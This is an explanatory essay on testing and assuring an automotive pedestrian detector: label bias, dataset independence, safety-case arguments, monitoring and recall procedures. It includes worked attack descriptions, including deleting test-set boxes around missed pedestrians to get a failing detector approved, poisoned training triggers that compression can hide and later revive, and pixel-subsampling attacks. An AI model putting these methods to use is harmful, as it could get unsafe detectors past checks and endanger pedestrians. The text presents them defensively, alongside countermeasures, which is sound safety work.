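Suppose the contractor labels both the training and the test images under instructions to skip anyone whose legs are hidden. The test set shows 4,000 distant night pedestrians with boxes and 500 without, most of them behind parked cars. The detector has learned to treat people with hidden legs as background, so it finds only 100 of the 500. It also misses 400 of the 4,000.

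The test gives a miss rate of 400 in 4,000, or 10 per cent, but the true rate is 800 in 4,500, or 17.8 per cent, which is above the 12 per cent limit. The test also counts the 100 correct detections as false alarms.

If the rule hides a share h of all the people, then

true miss rate = (1 − h)m + hmₕ

where m is the miss rate for people with boxes and mₕ the rate for people without. With m at 10 per cent and mₕ at 80, a rule that hides only 3 per cent of people raises the true rate to 12.1 per cent. Adding test images with labels of the same kind doesn't help. With 16,000 labelled people instead of 4,000, the upper confidence limit falls from 10.8 to 10.4 per cent, so the carmaker becomes more certain of a wrong figure.

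Other shared steps can cause the same problem:

| What both datasets share | Fault they can inherit | Why the test misses it | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Less noise than customers' cameras produce | No test image is as noisy as the road | Footage from several production cars |
| Codec | Faint figures blurred away | Neither the labels nor the detector include them | Raw images, labelled from the raw version |
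| Labelling team | A rule or habit that omits some people | Omitted people don't count as misses | A second team, or lidar |
| Supplier | People with a trigger and no box | Ignoring them counts as correct | Test images from somewhere else |

Lidar is useful because it does not depend on someone spotting people in a dark photograph. A program can list the person-sized objects that lidar detects within 70 metres, and an annotator can check each one that has no box. Lidar will also miss some distant people, but often for different reasons than annotators do.

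Test labels also have to be precise enough for the requirement. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a detector whose boxes may be at most 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. For a pedestrian 10 pixels wide, the box can be at most one pixel too wide. If annotators can't place a blurred edge to within a pixel, the test can't show whether the detector meets the requirement.

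### EASA's independence requirement

EASA's suggested ways of complying with objective DM-07 include allocating the test set independently of the training and validation sets in safety-related applications (DM-07-5), meaning it has "no common data point" with them. EASA asks for stricter independence in more critical applications. It also prefers real test data, with synthetic additions where appropriate, such as for conditions at the limit of an aircraft's flight envelope.

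The rule about common data points, read literally, would allow near-identical frames of one pedestrian in both sets, because each frame is a different data point. It would also allow both sets to share a camera, a codec and a faulty labelling rule. But under DM-07-5, developers should also check their datasets against the independence requirements in their own data quality requirements, so they can set stricter ones. For example, the carmaker could require that no drive, street, camera unit or annotator contribute to both the training set and the test set.

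A medical example shows why it matters whether data are split by image or by patient. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes an early pneumonia detector trained on ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its developers randomly put 80 per cent of the images in the training set and the rest in the validation set. If a patient has four images and one is in the validation set, the chance that at least one of the others is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. The model could therefore recognise patients instead of the disease. When the developers later split the images by patient, measured performance fell.

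Even with separate allocation, the labels and the detector may make the same mistakes. EASA raises a similar issue for duplicated components and suggests checking that items meant to be independent have uncorrelated errors. The carmaker can check its labels in the same way. Suppose a second team searches a sample of test images and finds 450 distant night pedestrians, 50 of whom have no box in the original labels. If the detector misses 10 per cent of the people with boxes and 80 per cent of those without, the original labels are a poor check on this detector.

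### Keeping the test set unseen

Separate collection means using different cars, camera units and streets, but the conditions must still match those the system will work in. A separate team should label the images, using instructions based on the hazard, such as "mark everyone the car could hit", not copied from the training set's instructions.

Schweighofer and colleagues, who present the audit catalogue of the Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA, say the development team should have no way to inspect the test data. This is difficult because engineers learn a great deal from looking at the people their detector missed, so the carmaker can give them a separate diagnostic set. A custodian outside the team then runs the final test and releases only the counts for each subgroup.

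Data preparation can also leak information from the test set. If engineers tune a denoiser or choose a JPEG setting by comparing results on the test images, they have fitted part of the system to those images. They should make these choices on the validation set and use the test set once, to confirm the result.

Besides keeping the raw test images, the custodian could collect another 10,000 and leave them unlabelled until an assessor asks for them. At 12 megabytes each, they would take up 120 gigabytes. If they show 800 distant night pedestrians and the detector misses 10 per cent of them, the upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 11.7 per cent, so the sample is just large enough for a final check against the 12 per cent limit.

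Overlap checks should start with the capture records. A program can look for drives, places and times that appear in both the training and test sets, then search for similar images that the records don't connect. An annotator can review the closest pairs. Some overlap will remain, such as a commuter who walks past two different test cars in the same coat.

Every use of the test set makes it less reliable for the next. Suppose engineers try 20 detectors that all have a true miss rate of 10 per cent. If the detectors' errors are independent, the best one would typically show a miss rate of about 9.1 per cent on 4,000 test pedestrians, purely by luck. Real versions of one detector miss many of the same people, so the effect would be smaller, but it always makes the chosen detector look better than it is.

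Each update tested is also another chance to approve a bad release. If ten releases were all just too poor to accept, and each had a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance of approving at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest the fallback procedure, which divides the total permitted chance of a wrong approval among the planned tests. With a total of 5 per cent and five releases, each starts with 1 per cent. If the first release passes, the second may use 2 per cent, and if that passes too, the third may use 3 per cent. If the third fails, its 3 per cent is lost and the fourth has only its own 1 per cent.

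This limits the risk from repeated testing, but it assumes that each result is statistically valid by itself. It can't correct for engineers who study the failures on one test set and fix exactly those cases. That requires fresh images, so the carmaker could replace the test set after a fixed number of releases and move the old images to the training set.

### What an attacker gains by altering only the test data

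Altering test data can get a dangerous detector approved. Suppose a detector misses 560 of 4,000 distant night pedestrians, a rate of 14 per cent. An intruder who can see the results deletes the boxes of 128 of the missed pedestrians. The recorded miss rate falls to 11.2 per cent (432 of 3,872), with an upper confidence limit just under 12 per cent, so the detector passes.

Deleting the test-set boxes around people the detector missed takes far less skill than planting a backdoor, and an intruder can do it after the detector is built. Deleting 128 boxes at random would hardly change the miss rate, so the intruder has to know which people the detector missed. The carmaker can make the attack much harder by signing the test labels before anyone runs a detector on them, and by denying editing rights to anyone who sees individual results.

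Someone who has poisoned the training data might also remove every image containing the trigger from the test set, so that no tester finds it by accident. A rival or a disgruntled employee might add false bounding boxes to the test set, so that a good detector fails and its release is delayed. An engineer has the same opportunities to tamper with the test data as an outsider, and might do so simply because of pressure to get a detector through testing.

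### A safety argument for the pedestrian detector

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), working at the British safety consultancy Adelard, wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems. The UK's defence science laboratory funded the work. In these templates, a safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. An argument may divide a claim into parts, make a vague term precise, replace one claim with an equivalent, or calculate a value. A "side claim" explains why the argument is justified.

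The carmaker starts with the claim that alterations to its data have not made the detector unsafe. "Unsafe" is too vague to test, so the first step makes it precise:

*In the conditions for which the carmaker will release it, the detector misses distant night pedestrians in at most 12 per cent of frames, and searches by stated methods have found no planted behaviour.*

The 12 per cent limit is a premise of the argument. The argument pattern of Hawkins and colleagues includes an explicit assumption that the safety requirements given to a machine-learning component are correct, and the safety case for the whole system has to support that assumption.

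The next step is to divide the claim by threat and add a claim about the test itself. Suppose the carmaker has fitted the brighter lens, rewritten its labelling instructions and reduced compression to four to one.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Natural noise stays within its margins | At the darkest required level, the miss rate rises by at most 0.3 points; an audit of 2,000 people finds 19 without boxes | Artificial darkness may be easier than real darkness |
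| Lossy compression costs less than 0.3 points | A comparison on 20,000 people gives an upper limit just under 0.3 | The pass is narrow, and some purchased images had already been compressed at unknown settings |
| Screening has found no poisoning | All files match their records; the screen caught 58 of 60 planted backdoors and found none in the released model | The trigger may be unlike any that the team planted |
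| The test result is trustworthy | Separate cars, streets and annotators; a second team finds few unlabelled people | Neither team can label somebody the camera failed to record |

The carmaker also tests the finished detector with all the permitted noise and compression applied at once. The detector misses 424 of 4,000 people, or 10.6 per cent, with an upper limit of 11.4 per cent.

Schweighofer and colleagues ask developers to set one overall error rate for all their minimum performance requirements, which makes each separate test stricter. The carmaker does not need these stricter tests for a single release if it approves the release only when every test passes. If a requirement is unmet, its test will wrongly pass at most 5 per cent of the time, so the chance of wrongly approving the release is also at most 5 per cent. The carmaker does need a stricter rule if it can retry a failed test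 or choose which results to present.

None of these percentages covers the doubts in the last column. Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating overall confidence "very much a research topic" and expect most teams to judge it qualitatively. The carmaker should therefore record each doubt and the reason for accepting it, rather than score the whole case as, for example, "97 per cent certain".

### How an assessor probes the argument

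Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a recording in which the detector misses a woman behind a parked van in all ten frames. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing it to be false. For example, the assessor might learn that the contractor's supervisor trained the second labelling team. The carmaker would then have to show that the second team didn't adopt the old rule about legs, perhaps by checking its labels against lidar.

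They also suggest building a counter-case, an argument for the opposite conclusion. An assessor trying to prove that the detector is unsafe at night will probably start with the test data, because the tests for noise, compression and their combined effect all use the same labels to count missed people. If those labels omit half-hidden people, all three results are in doubt.

An assessor should also check whether the division into threats is complete. Natural noise, lossy compression and poisoning don't cover everything that could go wrong with the data. A faulty processor, an unrecorded change of image size and overlap between the datasets all fall outside the first three claims. The carmaker could add a claim that no unrecorded operation has changed the data, and support it with its hashes and by repeating the conversions.

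The audits behind the TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue have turned up several typical mistakes. Schweighofer and colleagues don't say how often each one occurs, but these apply directly to the carmaker:

- developers put images from one video sequence in both the training and test sets;
- they process the whole dataset before dividing it, so the test images influence the processing;
- they imitate operating conditions with image filters and never collect the real ones;
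- they ignore a systematic weakness in rare cases because the overall score looks good enough;
- their test set is too small to support the claim.

On the last point, they give the example of a system that must be right more than 90 per cent of the time. Getting 94 of 100 test cases right is weak evidence that it meets this requirement, because a system that was right exactly 90 per cent of the time would do at least as well in about 12 per cent of such tests. Getting 188 of 200 right is the same score but stronger evidence, because that chance falls to about 3 per cent.

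The catalogue leaves data poisoning to future work, so an assessor who asked only its questions could miss that a safety case omits poisoning, as the SMIRK case does. The carmaker's threat model is a better source of questions about poisoning. Bloomfield and colleagues describe their templates as scaffolding that users have to adapt, so an assessor should be wary of a case whose wording matches a template too closely.

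### When one threat changes another

The claims can each be true and still be dangerous in combination. Compression, for example, can remove a trigger or strengthen it, because JPEG rounds some faint patterns down to zero and others up to nearly twice their strength. An attacker who knows the carmaker's compression setting can choose a pattern that JPEG will round up.

A trigger that compression has erased can also return. Suppose a supplier's raw images contain a trigger pattern that compression rounds to zero, and the carmaker trains on compressed copies. The detector can't learn the pattern, so screening finds nothing. If the engineers later retrain on the raw images to improve night performance, the new detector learns the backdoor. They should repeat the poisoning screen whenever they change how they process the training images.

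Denoising weakens small triggers more than large ones. Averaging over 3 × 3 pixels reduces independent noise to a third and the contrast of a one-pixel sticker to a ninth, so the sticker's contrast relative to the noise falls to a third. A coat with a bold pattern 10 pixels wide would lose much less contrast. A denoiser might therefore protect the car against stickers, but the carmaker shouldn't claim that it protects against triggers in general.

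Shrinking an image can reveal a trigger that was hard to see at full size. If a program keeps every third pixel in each direction and discards the rest, an attacker who changes only those pixels controls the whole small image while altering a ninth of the large one. An inspector looking at the original might mistake the changes for grain. Averaging each block of nine pixels instead makes the attack much harder. Inspectors should also look at the images as the detector receives them.

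Compression can also act as an accidental trigger. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a hypothetical model for recognising bird calls, trained on recordings from several sources. If one species comes mostly from lossy files and another from lossless ones, the model may learn to recognise the file format. Similarly, if the carmaker's purchased JPEG images show many pedestrians and its own raw footage mostly shows empty roads, the detector may treat JPEG's block edges as a sign of a pedestrian. Images from the car's camera have no such edges, so the detector could miss people on the road. Processing all the training images the same way reduces this risk, but the purchased images keep the marks of their earlier compression.

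Some interactions help, as when money spent on better labels also makes poisoning easier to detect. If honest mistakes leave an average of 2 per cent of an annotator's 10,000 pedestrians without boxes, 50 deliberate omissions raise the total 3.6 standard deviations above that average. Reducing the honest error rate to 0.5 per cent halves the standard deviation, so the same 50 omissions raise the total about 7.1 standard deviations above the new average.

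In an experiment by Ehrlich and colleagues, a network could barely detect traces of computer generation after light JPEG compression. A faint backdoor trigger might be just as fragile, but the experiment did not involve backdoors, so the carmaker should test its own processing. It can plant harmless triggers of several sizes and strengths in isolated copies of the raw data, train one detector on those copies and another on processed versions of them, and compare the attack success rates. The test images should go through whatever processing the car uses.

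### Watching the detector after release

EASA asks developers to decide in advance what data they will record in service, and to set the measures, thresholds and evaluation periods for judging that data. The records should cover accidents and near misses, and show whether the assumptions about operating conditions still hold. Developers also have to protect the integrity of these records.

Counting failures alone would be a slow way to detect a rise in the failure rate. Suppose 10,000 cars each drive 3,000 kilometres a year at night, or 30 million kilometres in all. At the tolerated rate of one failure in 10 million kilometres, the carmaker expects three failures a year. If it investigates when the count reaches seven in a year, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 3 per cent of years. But if the true rate doubled to six a year, the count would reach seven in only 39 per cent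 of years. The carmaker also needs warning signs that occur more often, such as drivers braking hard when the detector has reported nobody.

Changes in the incoming images can give an earlier warning, because they don't need labels. Schweighofer and colleagues use the bound

|errₚ − err_q| ≤ d(p, q)

where errₚ is the average error in the original conditions p, err_q the average error in the new conditions q, and d the distance between the two distributions. It assumes that the correct answer for any given image has not changed. If night driving rises from 30 to 40 per cent of the total and nothing else changes, d is 0.1, so the average error can rise by at most 10 points. With miss rates of 10 per cent at night and 2 per cent by day, the actual rise would be only 0.8 points. A large distance is a reason to test the detector on newly labelled images, not proof that it has got worse.

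This kind of monitoring is almost useless against a backdoor. If one image in a million contains the trigger, d hardly changes, even if the detector misses every person who wears it. Investigators should therefore look closely at individual failures and check whether the people involved had anything unusual in common.

Images from customers' cars can improve the next release, but the cars shouldn't learn from them directly. EASA does not currently accept aviation systems that keep learning in operation, and its proposed rules would also prevent such learning in safety-related systems, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the proposal was still awaiting responses to public comments. These rules don't bind carmakers, but the precaution makes sense for cars too, because a model that keeps changing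 in operation is no longer the one the assessor examined.

The carmaker should quarantine new images until it has checked their signatures, labelled them and screened them. It should also limit how many images it accepts from one place. If 200 of its cars pass a poster every day and each records 50 frames of it, the poster appears in 10,000 new frames a day. A cap of 20 frames per location per month would make putting up such a poster much less useful to an attacker.

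Besides the images that the detector got wrong, engineers need to collect a random sample, or they can't tell how common each condition is. After retraining, they should test the detector in all its operating conditions, not only those that prompted the update. Schweighofer and colleagues warn that networks can lose earlier abilities when they learn from new data, so a detector that improves in snow may get worse on dry roads.

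### When a dataset turns out to be corrupt

Suppose a supplier warns the carmaker, 18 months after release, that an intruder altered the labels on some of the images it sold. EASA describes a sequence for aircraft that adapts well to this case. The manufacturer collects and analyses the data, reports a possible unsafe condition and investigates it. If the condition is unsafe, the next steps are to decide what must be done and by when, and to issue an airworthiness directive that orders the work. For the carmaker, the steps might be:

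1. Stop all training on the supplier's images, and preserve a copy of the dataset, the logs and the affected models for investigators.
2. Use the provenance records to find every copy of the images, every model trained or tuned on them, and every test report that used them. Include models that started from an affected one.
3. Assess the hazard from each model on the road, using unaffected test images and any trigger that investigators have found.
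4. Restrict or withdraw the function if necessary, and tell the safety authority what has happened.
5. Remove everything from that source, retrain from scratch and repeat the tests.

The third step can begin before anyone has relabelled the images. Suppose the supplier's images contributed 120 of the 4,000 distant night pedestrians in the test set, and the original test recorded 400 misses, none of them among those 120. Leaving out the 120 suspect pedestrians gives a miss rate of 400 in 3,880, or 10.3 per cent. If the detector missed all 120, the rate would be 520 in 4,000, or 13 per cent. The limit lies between these two rates, so the carmaker has to relabel the 120 pedestrians before it can rely on the old result.

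Withdrawing the function can be less safe than keeping it. A braking system that misses 13 per cent of distant pedestrians instead of 12 still protects many people whom an inattentive driver would hit. But if investigators find a trigger that makes the car brake hard on an empty motorway, switching off automatic braking at high speed may be right. The carmaker should agree the criteria for such decisions before release, when nobody is defending a product already on sale. It can return to an earlier version only if the records show that it never used the affected data.

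The retrained detector also needs fresh test images, because by then the engineers will have spent weeks studying the old ones and will know which people the detector tends to miss.
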